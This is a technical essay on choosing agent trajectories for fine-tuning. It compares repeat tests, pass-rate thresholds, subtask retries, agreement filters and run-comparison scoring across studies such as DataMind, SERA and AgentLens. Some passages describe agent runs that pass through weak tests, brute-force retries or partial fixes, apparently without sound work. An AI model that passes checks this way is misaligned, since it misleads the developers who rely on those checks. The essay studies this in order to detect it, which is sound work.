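In the two-path example, the sound method succeeds at a rate of 0.9 and the guess at 0.2, and 47% of the runs that pass the filter are guesses. Now suppose that the developer can repeat the path a run took and keeps the run only if all $m$ repeats succeed. With $w$ for how often the agent takes each path and $s$ for how often that path succeeds, the guesses make up this share of what is left:

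$$\frac{w_{\text{guess}}\,s_{\text{guess}}^{\,m+1}}{w_{\text{guess}}\,s_{\text{guess}}^{\,m+1}+w_{\text{sound}}\,s_{\text{sound}}^{\,m+1}}$$

| Repeats, all successful | Share of guesses in the data | Sound successes that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 100% |
| 1 | 16% | 90% |
| 2 | 4% | 81% |
| 3 | 1% | 73% |

In this model, each repeat divides the odds that a success was a guess by 4.5, which cleans the data as much as another round of sampling and fine-tuning. Repeats are therefore especially useful when a student copies a teacher only once. They also take fairly little compute, because the developer can stop at the first failure. In this example, the three-repeat test takes about two extra runs per success on average.

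The test discards 27% of the sound successes. If a developer relaxes it to require only two successes in three repeats, it keeps 97% of them, and guesses make up 9% of the data.

Requiring repeated successes works much less well against the sloppy shortcut that succeeds 60% of the time. If the agent takes that shortcut in 80% of its attempts, the shortcut still accounts for 44% of the data kept after three successful repeats. Reducing that share to 1% takes 14 repeats, and only 23% of the sound successes would pass all of them.

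### Repeating the task is a different test

Giving the agent the same task again does not show whether an earlier success came from the sound method or a guess, because the agent chooses its path afresh. In the example, a new run succeeds 34% of the time in either case. If the developer keeps a run only when three new runs all succeed, 3.9% of the sound successes and 3.9% of the guesses remain. The data shrinks by a factor of 25, and 47% of it still consists of guesses.

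A threshold on the task's pass rate has the same problem. A developer who keeps only tasks with a pass rate above 50% discards every run on this task, including the 53% of successes that used the sound method. The pass rate doesn't even show that a sound method exists, since an agent that always guessed and was right 34% of the time would have the same pass rate.

Pass rates still reveal differences between tasks. Suppose the agent takes the sound path 80% of the time on another task. Its pass rate there is 76%, and only 5% of its successes are guesses. Selecting tasks with high pass rates would therefore reduce the overall share of guesses, but it would also remove harder tasks, and it can't separate a sound run from a lucky one on the same task.

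### Testing the path itself

One way to hold the path fixed is to save the environment's state and the agent's history partway through a run, then sample several continuations from there. *WEFT* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2026), a system for training tool-using agents, does this by taking snapshots of databases and files, so that many attempts can start from an identical state without replaying the earlier steps.

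Where to put the save point depends on where the luck came from. If an agent requests a restaurant table without checking availability, the developer can save the state just before the request and repeat it for a range of evenings, which will show that the approach is unreliable. But no save point works when the agent guessed a fact, because saving before the guess lets the agent choose a different path, while saving after it keeps the lucky answer in every continuation. For Bronder's artificial tables with a missing value, a fair repeat would keep the guess and change the hidden value.

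Another approach is to write down the plan that a successful run followed and give it to new runs. The plan has to describe the method without giving the answer. Replaying the exact commands proves little in a deterministic environment. For the shop orders, a developer could test the plan "average the amounts by region and pick the highest" on files from other months, which would reveal that it fails to select March.

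A developer can also run the task many times, group the runs by method, and calculate a pass rate for each group. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) offers some of the tools for this. It distinguishes consistency of outcomes from consistency of trajectories, and measures the latter by comparing how often runs use each action and in what order. Grouping doesn't require snapshots, but it requires many runs. In the two-path example, it takes 20 attempts on average to get four that follow the sound path. Comparing actions can also miss important differences in method. For example, a run that selects March and one that fails to may both involve reading the file, running one Python command and giving an answer.

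### Why does an agent succeed once and then fail?

All of these tests treat a failed repeat as evidence against the original run. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) give reasons to be careful about this in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, a study of agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software. Agent S3 with GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times.

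Random token choice explains only part of the variation between runs. Three smaller models were tested without it, by always taking the most probable token and making the computation reproducible. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but it fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. All three still succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others, so variation must also have come from the environment.

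They also had each of these models write a plan and follow it in every run, again without random word choice. Compared with ordinary sampling, pass^3 changed little for Qwen and UI-TARS-1.5 and rose to 18.8% for OpenCUA. Runs can evidently still vary a lot when the plan is fixed, so a developer who replays plans should expect sound ones to fail fairly often.

Experiments on three stronger models varied the environment, the instructions and the source of the plan. The table gives pass^3, which with three runs per task is the share of tasks on which all three succeeded.

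| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions, plan drawn from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, with the plan revised once | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Clearer instructions helped all three models. The original wording often allowed several reasonable interpretations, but the check accepted only one. An agent could therefore succeed by happening to choose the intended interpretation, then fail next time with equally competent work. Rerunning the task would show that the success was unreliable, but the fault is in the task, so rewriting it would be better than discarding the run. The size of the improvement is a little uncertain because the rewriters consulted the scoring code,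 although they tried not to give away solutions.

The plans in the last two rows came from comparing successful and failed runs of the same task. They helped GPT-5 and Kimi but not Claude. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that Claude, which often works through code, made changes that their system for describing runs couldn't capture. They conclude that a key cause of unreliability is that agents switch between better and worse strategies, as in the two-path example. The mixed results make this conclusion less certain than the finding about instructions.

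### How little three attempts reveal

Few developers can run 20 attempts per task, and fewer attempts give only a rough estimate of the pass rate. The standard exact 95% confidence interval for one success in three attempts runs from about 1% to 91%. For three successes in three, it runs from about 29% to 100%, and even for 20 in 20 it starts at about 83%. Milletarì and Kundu warn that the usual formula for the standard error gives zero when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, which doesn't mean that the true rate is exactly 100% or 0%.

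The earlier result that three repeats reduce guesses to 1% of the data assumed only two paths, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.2. Three successes are good evidence for a rate of 0.9 over 0.2, but poor evidence for 0.9 over 0.6. A developer who doesn't know the alternatives should trust a short run of successes much less.

Real training sets are often based on about this much evidence. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.8-Max three attempts at each of 3,000 tasks. Each task was to write a program that reproduced the behaviour of existing scientific and technical software. The model solved 838 of the tasks at least once.

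| Successes in three attempts | Tasks | Trajectories kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 383 | 383 |
| 2 | 326 | 652 |
| 3 | 129 | 387 |
| Total | 838 | 1,422 |

Of the solved tasks, 46% had a single success and only 15% had three. Li, Shi and colleagues then expanded the data to 3,000 training examples by duplicating trajectories, mostly those from tasks with only one success. This gives extra weight to the runs with the least evidence that the teacher could repeat them.

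This choice has a reasonable defence. A program passed only if it matched the original software on inputs the agent had never seen, which is hard to do by guessing, so many of the single successes were probably sound solutions to difficult tasks. The counts may also understate how repeatable these successes were. Missing runs counted as failures, and the first attempt produced 685 successes while the two later ones produced only 737 between them, so some tasks may have had fewer than three real attempts.

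The student improved from 47.9% to 53.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and beat students trained on four other datasets with the same number of training tokens. But the comparison combines the effects of the tasks, the strict check and the repetition, so we can't tell whether the extra weight on single successes helped.

### Retrying until something passes

Many developers use extra attempts for the opposite purpose, to get at least one success from every task. This makes lucky successes more likely. A guess that works 5% of the time has a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, and an 81% chance in 32 attempts.

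An agent might have a sound method that works 90% of the time on 100 tasks, and only a guess that works 5% of the time on 100 harder ones. If the developer keeps one success per task, one attempt at each task yields about 90 sound runs and 5 lucky guesses. Four attempts yield about 100 and 19, and 32 attempts yield about 100 and 81. Going from one attempt to 32 with the same agent therefore raises the share of guesses in the data from about 5% to 45%.

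The limit of one success per task causes this. If the developer kept every success, the share would stay at 5% however many attempts there were, but the easy tasks would supply nearly all the data, which is why developers impose such limits. As a simple compromise, the developer can record how many attempts each success took and be more suspicious of one that took 32.

An early check on mathematics problems gives some reason to distrust rare successes. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) introduced Minerva, a model that wrote out solutions without using tools. They read its answers to 100 randomly chosen problems and estimated that about 8% of those with a correct final answer had wrong or incomplete reasoning. For problems where only one of 256 sampled solutions reached the correct answer, the figure was about 30%.

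Difficulty alone could explain much of the gap, because problems with one correct answer in 256 attempts are hard, and on the hardest of the five difficulty levels the ordinary rate of unacceptable reasoning was also 30%. About 70% of these very rare successes had acceptable reasoning, so a low pass rate is a reason to examine a run more closely, but not to treat every rare success as luck.

Mao and colleagues use retries at a finer scale. Their teacher, Kimi K3, works through a long task as a series of subtasks, typically around 20, each with its own check. When the teacher fails a subtask, the system restores the state from just before it and lets the teacher try again, up to four attempts per subtask. Once every subtask has passed, the system joins the successful segments into one training trajectory and leaves out the failed attempts.

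Retrying each subtask produces successful runs far more often than retrying the whole run. If each of 20 subtasks has a 90% chance of success, a run without retries completes all of them 12% of the time. Four attempts at the whole run would produce at least one success 40% of the time, but four attempts at each subtask would do so 99.8% of the time. The drawback is that when subtasks are harder, the student trains on unbroken series of 20 successes that its teacher would almost never produce without retries. If each subtask has a 50% chance of success, a run without retries would succeed about once in a million attempts, while a run with four attempts at each subtask would succeed 28% of the time.

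Whether that is harmful depends on why the subtasks were hard. Retrying a subtask doesn't make guesses a larger share of its successes, because the first success is no more likely to be a guess than any other. But retrying does admit more subtasks that the teacher could only have passed by guessing. However, checking each subtask removes some lucky successes that a single final check would miss, such as those where two errors cancel out.

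Mao and colleagues compared retrying subtasks with retrying whole runs, using the same pool of tasks and the same number of accepted trajectories. With up to three retries, the student trained on subtask retries scored 1.85 points higher on one benchmark of long office-style workflows, 2.17 points higher on another, and about the same on a third. So any extra luck did not outweigh the benefits. However, both students trained on data from retries, so the experiment can't measure how much harm retries themselves do.

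The same snapshots could also help measure luck. After a subtask passes, a developer could restore the state from just before it and run it three more times. This still repeats the task rather than the path the agent took, but a short subtask leaves the agent fewer ways to proceed, so repeating the task comes closer to repeating the path. Mao and colleagues already draw several samples from one saved state in their later RL stage and use the differences in outcome as a training signal. In the SFT stage they stop at the first success, so a subtask that would pass every time and one that passed on its fourth attempt contribute equally to the training data.

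## Does agreement between separate attempts show that a run is worth learning from?

Repeating a run is informative only if a check can tell success from failure, and many tasks don't have one. For example, a question about a newly downloaded spreadsheet may have no known answer, and a private codebase may have few tests. A developer can instead compare the attempts with each other. A self-consistency filter keeps trajectories only if separate attempts at the same task reach the same answer.

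Agreement can be strong evidence that an answer is right, but much weaker evidence that the method behind it was sound. Requiring agreement helped one data-analysis agent, but stricter filtering had no detectable benefit in a coding project that used a looser kind of agreement.

### How often do wrong attempts agree?

The filter assumes that independent errors rarely coincide. Suppose each attempt is right with probability $p$, and the errors fall evenly on $M$ possible wrong answers. Then $k$ attempts all give the right answer with probability $p^k$, and all give the same wrong answer with probability

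$$M\left(\frac{1-p}{M}\right)^k = \frac{(1-p)^k}{M^{k-1}}$$

If there are $M$ plausible wrong answers, two wrong attempts match with probability $1/M$, and three with probability $1/M^2$. For a numerical answer with 100 plausible wrong values, the probability is 1% for two attempts and 0.01% for three. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so wrong attempts always match. The table shows how many of the answers that pass the filter are wrong.

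| Possible wrong answers | Attempts that must agree | Wrong, if attempts are right 60% of the time | Wrong, if attempts are right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (yes or no) | 2 | 31% | 84% |
| 1 (yes or no) | 3 | 23% | 93% |
| 2 (one of three regions) | 2 | 18% | 73% |
| 2 (one of three regions) | 3 | 7% | 76% |
| 100 (a number) | 2 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 100 (a number) | 3 | 0.003% | 0.1% |

Suppose an agent is right with probability $p$ and its errors are spread evenly over $M$ wrong answers, so each wrong answer has probability $(1-p)/M$. Each extra attempt that agrees then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by $p$ divided by $(1-p)/M$. If the agent is right 30% of the time and has to name one of three regions, each wrong region has a 35% chance, so agreement makes the answer less likely to be right. Filtering for agreement would then keep a higher share of wrong answers than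 the 70% that a single attempt produces.

Agreement is also most reliable when errors are spread evenly across the possible wrong answers. If an agent is right 60% of the time on a numerical question, but half of its errors land on one tempting wrong value, three matching attempts are wrong 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.003% when errors are spread evenly. A mistake that every attempt makes will pass an agreement check no matter how many attempts there are.

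Even when the answer is right, agreement between attempts doesn't distinguish a sound run from a lucky one. Repeating the task doesn't either, because the other attempts don't show how this one reached its answer. In the shop-order task, an attempt that skips selecting March can give the same answer as two careful ones.

Like a threshold on pass rates, the agreement filter can still make a whole dataset cleaner by favoring easier tasks. Suppose a developer has equal numbers of two-path tasks on which the agent takes the sound path 20% of the time and 80% of the time. If the developer could identify and keep every correct run, 18% of the kept runs would be guesses. If the developer instead keeps runs only when all three attempts at a task agree, and wrong answers never match, the share of guesses falls to 9%. However, the harder tasks' share of the data also falls, from 31% to 8%.

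### Three attempts and a judge

DataMind, the training recipe in *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents*, relies on agreement because its questions came without answers. The researchers collected 3,960 spreadsheets and 1,954 databases, then had the model DeepSeek-V3 write questions about them from the column names, sample rows and similar information. To make some questions harder, they chained several kinds of analysis together, so that the result of one became the input of the next. The pipeline then produced trajectories as follows:

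1. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.1, attempts each question three times. It follows a general workflow that the researchers wrote by hand for that category of question.
2. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether all three answers are equivalent and complete. Numbers count as equivalent if they are within 3% of each other.
3. If the answers match, the judge picks the most concise and accurate of the three trajectories for the training set.
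4. If they don't match, the teacher tries again with its earlier attempts and the judge's reasoning in view, and the judge repeats the comparison.
5. Simple rules remove trajectories with the wrong format, garbled or mixed-language text, or a final answer longer than 1,024 tokens.

This left 11,707 trajectories. Step 4 includes a retry partly because agreement favors easy questions, as in the calculation above. For categories where the attempts often disagreed, the researchers also replaced the general workflow with more detailed instructions.

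Both remedies recover harder questions, but they make the attempts less independent. In the retry, all three new attempts start from the same failed attempts and the same critique. If the critique contains a wrong reading of the question, all three may repeat it, and their agreement is then weak evidence that the answer is correct. Shared instructions can have a similar effect, even on the initial attempts. The 3% tolerance can also let flawed attempts pass, since one that left in a few duplicate orders might produce an average close enough to the correct one.

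To find out which parts of the selection mattered, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on four versions of the data, using SFT alone. They tested the resulting models on DABench and TableBench, which contain questions about tables, and on BIRD, which requires database queries.

| Agreement required | Trajectories used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The judge's pick | The standard recipe |
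| Yes | One of the agreeing runs at random | About as good, and clearly better on DABench |
| Yes | Every agreeing run | Best on all three benchmarks |
| No | Every run | The largest drop, with lower pass@1 and pass@3 on all three benchmarks |

It is unclear why the version with every agreeing run succeeded. The paper credits the variety of approaches in the data, but this version also had about three times as many trajectories as the standard recipe, and the paper acknowledges that it can't rule out an effect from the extra data.

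Data volume is less likely to explain the poor result without the filter, because that version used every run the teacher produced and so should have had at least as much data as any other. Adding the runs that disagreed evidently did more harm than the extra data did good. This is the best evidence here that a self-consistency filter can improve SFT.

However, the comparison doesn't show what was wrong with the runs that the filter removed. Some presumably had wrong answers. Others may have been competent attempts at ambiguous questions, which a model will sometimes write when it works from column names. Three good analysts could give three different answers to such a question, and the filter would discard them all. So the benefit could come as much from better questions as from better runs.

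The judge was meant to pick the best of three runs that had reached the same answer, which is roughly what a developer would want in order to separate sound methods from lucky ones. Training on its picks worked no better than training on runs picked at random. The paper suggests that the judge may have favored a certain style and so made the data less varied, which fits with random picks giving equal or higher pass@3 on all three benchmarks. Another judge, or one instructed to look for unsupported steps, might do better.

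These results concern SFT, but the released DataMind models were also trained with RL, so their scores don't measure what filtered SFT achieves by itself. After a warm-up on the 11,707 trajectories, training combined the SFT loss with an RL loss, and the weight on SFT fell gradually from 0.9 to 0.05. The released 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.10% on the three benchmarks, and the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 71.16%, slightly above the teacher's 70.58%.

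The SFT data still seems to have affected the final result. In a smaller experiment with 3,843 examples, models that had more SFT before RL gained less from RL but finished with higher scores. The agreed answers also served as the answer key during RL, so if three attempts agreed on a wrong answer, the student would first learn to imitate it and then earn rewards for repeating it.

### Reproducing a change from its description

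Code is harder to compare than numbers because two programmers can fix the same bug with different lines. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures partial agreement. Its method trains coding agents by SFT alone and doesn't require the code to have tests.

A shortage of resources led the team to this approach. Dettmers (2026), one of the researchers, recalls that they had 32 graphics processors and basically one person working on the project, so running tests on every example wasn't feasible. Instead, they planted bugs in working code and accepted a repair if it overlapped by at least 50% with the correct one. But the teacher model had only vague hints about where each bug was, and it often improved something else. The team decided to accept this and stopped planting bugs altogether.

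In the final method, each example takes two runs of the teacher, usually GLM-4.5-Air:

1. The original run starts from a working codebase. The researchers tell the teacher that there is a certain type of bug related to a randomly chosen function, although they haven't planted one. The teacher explores the code and changes something, perhaps by handling a missed case or tidying a confusing passage.
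2. The teacher writes a description of the change, in the style of a request that a programmer might post to a project. It has the whole original trajectory in view, including the final code.
3. The reproduction run starts again from the unchanged codebase with only this description, and the teacher tries to make the same change.

The researchers sample from 51 types of bug, so one function can yield many examples. After the original run, the teacher also judges whether its own change fits the prompt, but rejects only about 2% of its attempts.

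Each run ends in a patch, which lists the lines added and removed. If $P_1$ is the set of changed lines in the original patch and $P_2$ the set in the reproduction, the agreement score is the line-level recall

$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|}$$

the share of the original changes that the reproduction contains. Say the original patch changes four lines, and the reproduction makes three of those changes and five others. Then $r = 3/4 = 0.75$. The five extra changes don't lower the score, so a reproduction could include everything in the original, break something else, and still score 1. A reproduction that fixed the same problem in different words could score 0.

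A high score also doesn't mean the original change was good. If the teacher introduced an error and described it clearly, a faithful reproduction would contain the same error. The method resembles testing a successful run by giving its written plan to a new run. But here the description specifies the change to make more than how to find it, so a match mainly shows that the teacher can carry out a well-described change.

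Shen and colleagues offer evidence that recall tracks correctness. Across 1,036 evaluations on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects, recall was very highly correlated with the share of issues resolved according to the projects' tests. But each data point is a whole evaluation, so the correlation shows that agents which resolve more issues also write patches closer to the reference. It doesn't establish that recall can pick out the correct patches from a single agent. The reference patches were also presumably the developers' own fixes, whereas in the training data the reference is the teacher's unchecked first attempt.

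### Does stricter agreement make better training data?

To test this, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on reproduction runs selected with four minimum values of $r$, from 0 to 1. They used only trajectories that fit within 32,000 tokens and compared the students at several dataset sizes, up to 7,400 examples. All four thresholds led to similar scores on SWE-bench Verified, although higher thresholds should have produced better students if agreement were important. Training on the original runs, which had not been compared with anything, also led to similar scores.

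The statistical test gave $p = 0.066$, meaning that differences this large would arise about 7% of the time if the threshold had no effect. This is weak support for calling the thresholds equivalent. The test covered four thresholds with three random seeds each, and Shen and colleagues warn that three seeds can't reliably detect differences below 2 or 3 percentage points. Still, they judged the unfiltered runs equal to or better than the filtered ones, so the data doesn't suggest that a stricter threshold helps.

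The same experimental setup could detect other differences in the data, as the table shows. Scores are the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved. The students are all versions of Qwen3-32B, and the teacher is GLM-4.5-Air.

| Change to the training data | Examples | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the teacher's reasoning, instead of keeping only its tool calls | 4,200 | 23.0 | 41.0 |
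| When cutting off long trajectories, use those that lose the fewest steps instead of a random selection | 3,000 | 37.5 | 43.0 |
| Add more examples | 7,400 to 16,000 | 44.0 | 46.6 |

Results at the different agreement thresholds stayed within 2.9 points of each other, so any effect of agreement was much smaller than that of reasoning and probably smaller than that of careful truncation. It was also similar to what a developer could gain by roughly doubling the data. A strict threshold leaves less data, so it would have to improve data quality noticeably to make up for the loss.

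Shen and colleagues acted on this result by training their main model, SERA-32B, on about 25,000 reproduction runs from the stronger teacher GLM-4.6, with no agreement requirement. SERA-32B resolved 49.5% of the issues, compared with 24.4% for Qwen3-32B before this training. They still required $r \ge 0.5$ for some of the data when they specialized models to particular codebases.

However, a threshold of zero accepts every reproduction, presumably including many that closely matched the original. The experiment therefore compared a strict selection with a mixed pool, rather than good runs with bad ones. If most of the mixed pool was sound, removing the rest would make little difference even if the rest was harmful.

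Comparisons with other projects suggest that the data was reasonably good. The earlier SWE-smith project plants bugs in code and uses tests to confirm that the teacher has fixed them. With the same teacher, the same student and 4,776 examples each, the student scored 30.0% when trained on SERA data with perfect recall and 25.3% when trained on SWE-smith data. Part of this gap may come from the choice of student, because an older Qwen model scored 32.6% when trained on a somewhat larger sample of SWE-smith data. In another comparison, training on SERA data gave a score of 48.5%, against 49.9% for BugPilot's base mixture of bug-fixing data, with about 10% fewer examples. Data without tests can therefore compete with tested data, but the datasets in these comparisons differed in their tasks as well as their checks.

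### Why did agreement help in one project and not the other?

One explanation is that agreement served different purposes. In DataMind, it was the only evidence that an answer was right, and the benchmarks scored students on their answers. Without the agreement filter, the student trained on whatever the teacher produced, including plain errors.

In SERA, the teacher tried to reproduce the original run using a description of what that run had done. The two runs were not independent, so the calculation about coinciding errors doesn't apply. Agreement depended on how much the description revealed, and the runs could disagree just because the teacher had written the same thing in a different way. Filtering by agreement may therefore remove good runs along with bad ones, which would leave the average quality about the same.

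Shen and colleagues favor another explanation, that a student can learn general skills from imperfect runs. A trajectory that ends in a flawed patch may still show how to search a codebase, interpret a request, and turn an intention into an edit. Early in training, these skills could matter more than whether the final code is correct. Dettmers adds that a colleague experienced in RL told the team that training on incorrect data often works well in RL too, and other research on reasoning suggests the same.

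The original runs fit this explanation. They used vague prompts and no comparison, and the student learned about as much from them as from the reproductions. But they would also fit a simpler explanation, that the teacher was competent and most of its changes were fine. The researchers had no tests for these changes, so they couldn't count how many were wrong, and the student's success doesn't necessarily mean it learned from mistakes.

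If unfiltered data helps because it teaches general skills, the benefit should end once the student has learned them. Shen and colleagues suggest that correct code may become necessary once the student has mastered navigation and editing, but say they couldn't test this at their scale. Their largest threshold comparison used 7,400 examples and a student that resolved fewer than half of the benchmark's issues, so it doesn't show what would happen with a stronger student that already has these skills and mainly needs to make fewer errors.

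Selection can still matter for agents that write code or run commands, despite the SERA result. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) compared command-line trajectories that passed a task-specific checking program with trajectories that GPT-5.1 judged successful without executing anything. Students trained on the program-checked runs did better at every size from 1,000 to 8,000 trajectories. That range includes the sizes Shen and colleagues used, so a small dataset alone doesn't make the choice of filter irrelevant. The two studies' filters used different kinds of evidence, and a program that inspects the result can detect failures that a comparison of changed lines would miss.

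Neither DataMind nor SERA tested these explanations directly. Each varied the filter and measured the student, which shows whether the filter helped in that project but not why. The projects also differed in the size of the student, the kind of task and the teacher, any of which could have contributed.

A direct test would need tasks with a hidden answer key or test suite. A developer could sort the teacher's runs into four groups, according to whether they agreed with other attempts and whether they were correct, then train students on equal numbers from each. If students learned as much from wrong runs that agreed with other attempts as from correct runs that did, that would support the general-skills explanation. If they learned the same amount from correct runs whether or not those runs agreed with others, agreement would be useful only as a substitute for a missing answer key. The test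 still wouldn't identify lucky successes, because a run can be correct and agree with every other attempt while skipping the step that made the others reliable. To find those runs, a developer has to compare the steps each run took.

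## Can a repeatable solution path be found by comparing many runs of one task?

Comparing runs can show which steps tend to accompany success. To establish that a particular path is repeatable, the comparison must include enough runs that followed that path, as well as runs that failed.

Suppose an agent attempts the shop-order task ten times and answers correctly six times. A developer could line up the ten trajectories and count how often each step appears:

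| Step | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Print the first rows | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Select the March orders | 5 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| Draw a chart | 1 of 6 | 2 of 4 |

Every run, successful or not, began by printing the first rows, so that step doesn't explain why some runs succeeded. Selecting March does seem to matter, and the one success that skipped it is worth examining.

Real trajectories are much harder to line up. Two agents may do the same thing with different commands, so the developer needs a rule for when two steps match. The developer also has to decide what to do with a successful path that few runs took, since it could be a lucky success or a good idea. Three studies from 2026 handle these problems in different ways, and only one went on to train a model.

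### Merging passing runs into a reference

The earlier figure that 10.7% of passing coding runs were lucky comes from *AgentLens*, which scores each run by comparing it with other passing runs of the same task. Its data came from runs of eight models, all since superseded, on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The method needs at least five passing runs of a task to build a reference, and 47 of the tasks had that many. These 47 tasks had 1,136 passing runs and 679 failing ones.

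The method has three stages:

1. A set of rules labels each step as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The label depends on what came before. Reading a test file is exploration if the agent hasn't edited anything yet, but may be verification afterwards.
2. The software merges five passing runs into a branching diagram. Runs stay on one branch while their steps match and split where they diverge, so each route through the diagram is a known solution. Two steps can match if they concern the same function, if they cover overlapping lines of a file, or if they run similar search commands.
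3. The software scores another run from 0 to 100 against this reference, which never includes the run being scored.

Half of the score comes equally from coverage, the share of the best-matching route that the run also visited, and from coherence, which measures whether the run moved forward through the stages. With $F$ for the number of forward moves between stages, $B$ for backward moves, $r$ for blind retries and $T$ for all transitions between steps, coherence is approximately

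$$\frac{F}{F+B}\left(1-\frac{r}{T}\right)$$

An agent that reads, edits and tests has a coherence of 1. If the test fails and the agent goes back to read more code, edits again and retests, it makes four forward moves and one backward move, so its coherence is 0.8. The method therefore slightly penalizes a run for finding and fixing a mistake.

Another 40% of the score depends on whether the run included the same stages as the reference, followed a similar order and matched its individual steps. The last 10 points are for passing. A passing run is "ideal" if it scores at least 70, "solid" from 47 up to 70, and "lucky" below 47. Of the passing runs, 229 (20.2%) were ideal, 785 (69.1%) were solid and 122 (10.7%) were lucky.

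The software then sorted the lucky runs into five kinds:

| Kind | Runs | Average steps | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | 3 | Makes a quick fix and never tests it |
| Brute force | 42 | 36 | Repeats similar attempts until one works |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | 12 | Makes a partial fix that the tests accept |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 50 | Searches at length without a clear aim |
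| Divergent but valid | 15 | 16 | Solves the task in a way the reference lacks |

In one extreme case, GPT-4.1 took 100 steps and 2.6 million tokens to make a one-line fix. The relevant tests passed at step 43, but the agent kept exploring for the last 57 steps. An outcome filter would have kept the whole run for training.

### How lucky were the lucky passes?

These runs are lucky in a different sense from runs that would usually fail if repeated. *AgentLens* judges how a run proceeded and doesn't test whether the same approach would succeed again. Brute-force runs, about a third of the total, fit the idea of luck fairly well because the agent keeps trying until something works. But an agent that always persists might succeed most of the time.

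The other kinds fit less well. Claude Opus 4.6, which passed 77.3% of its attempts overall, produced 17 of the 19 minimal and unverified runs, so many of these quick fixes may have been reliable work by a capable model. Incomplete implementations passed because the tests had gaps, and the same partial fix would probably pass again. The divergent runs were penalized mainly for being unusual, and without them the lucky share falls to 9.4%.

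Some evidence also suggests that the score doesn't track repeatability. If low scores identified successes that were hard to repeat, passing runs should score lower on tasks that agents often fail. Across the 47 tasks, however, the share of failed runs did not correlate with the average score of the passing runs ($r = 0.00$). This isn't conclusive, because different models succeeded on different tasks, but it is a reason not to treat a low score as a sign of a low chance of success.

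The score has a large effect on how the models compare:

| Model | Pass rate | Rank by pass rate | Rank by quality of passing runs | Lucky share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 3 | 6 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 4 | 7 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 5 | 8 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 6 | 5 | 15.3% |
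| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7 | 4 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 8 | 3 | 4.1% |

GPT-4o failed most often, on about two thirds of its attempts, so it isn't dependable. But its successes were comparatively orderly, with a low lucky share. This isn't just because it solved easier tasks, since the quality ranking was the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved at least once. A developer choosing a teacher might therefore want to look at both columns.

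The validation is strongest for the stage labels. Five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 steps and reached a consensus on 192, and the rules matched 93.8% of those consensus labels. For the scoring, the researchers tested whether a closely related score could separate passing runs from failing ones. A random passing run outscored a random failing one about 77% of the time. Comparing each run with individual passing runs, without merging them, raised this to about 81%, but that method can't show where a run diverged from the known solutions.

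Neither check directly tests the line between lucky and sound successes. The cutoff of 47 came from the related score, where it best separated passes from failures in a pilot study. No human judged whether the runs below it had succeeded by luck. The lucky share also depends on the choice of reference runs. It fell to 8.3% when the researchers drew new references that excluded every run by the model being scored. Lucky runs in a reference can make similar behaviour look normal, but removing them raised the share only from 8.3% to 9.2%.

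One task deserves particular caution because it supplied 16 of the 122 lucky runs. It concerned a fault in a library for making web requests, and five of its passing runs scored 88, 67, 33, 32 and 22. The run that scored 88 fixed the fault, added a test and reviewed the change. The two lowest-scoring runs apparently passed without editing the faulty source code. Either the tests pass without the fix, or an edit is missing from the recorded steps. Neither would be an example of an agent making a lucky guess.

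*AgentLens* suggests using its scores to choose training data but doesn't test this. It proposes fine-tuning one model on high-scoring passes and another on an equal number of randomly chosen passes, then comparing them on new tasks. Until someone runs that comparison, it is unclear whether removing the lowest-scoring tenth of passes would noticeably improve the fine-tuned model.

### The tools that successful runs share

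*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compares runs more simply, looking only at which tools they used. The data came from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using software such as email, spreadsheets and online shops.

For each task, Lee defines a canonical tool set $C$ that contains every tool used in more than half of the successful runs. If $T$ is the set of tools in a particular run, its overlap with the canonical set is

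$$A = \frac{|T \cap C|}{|T \cup C|}$$

This measure, called Jaccard similarity, is the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It ignores the order in which the agent used the tools and how often it used each one.

In one Toolathlon task, the agent must collect data about a software project and save it. The canonical set has three tools, which fetch structured data, write a file and declare the task finished. A run that used exactly these three would have an overlap of $3/3 = 1$. A run that fetched the structured data, then fetched a web page and stopped, would share one tool with the canonical set. The two sets contain four different tools between them, so the overlap would be $1/4 = 0.25$.

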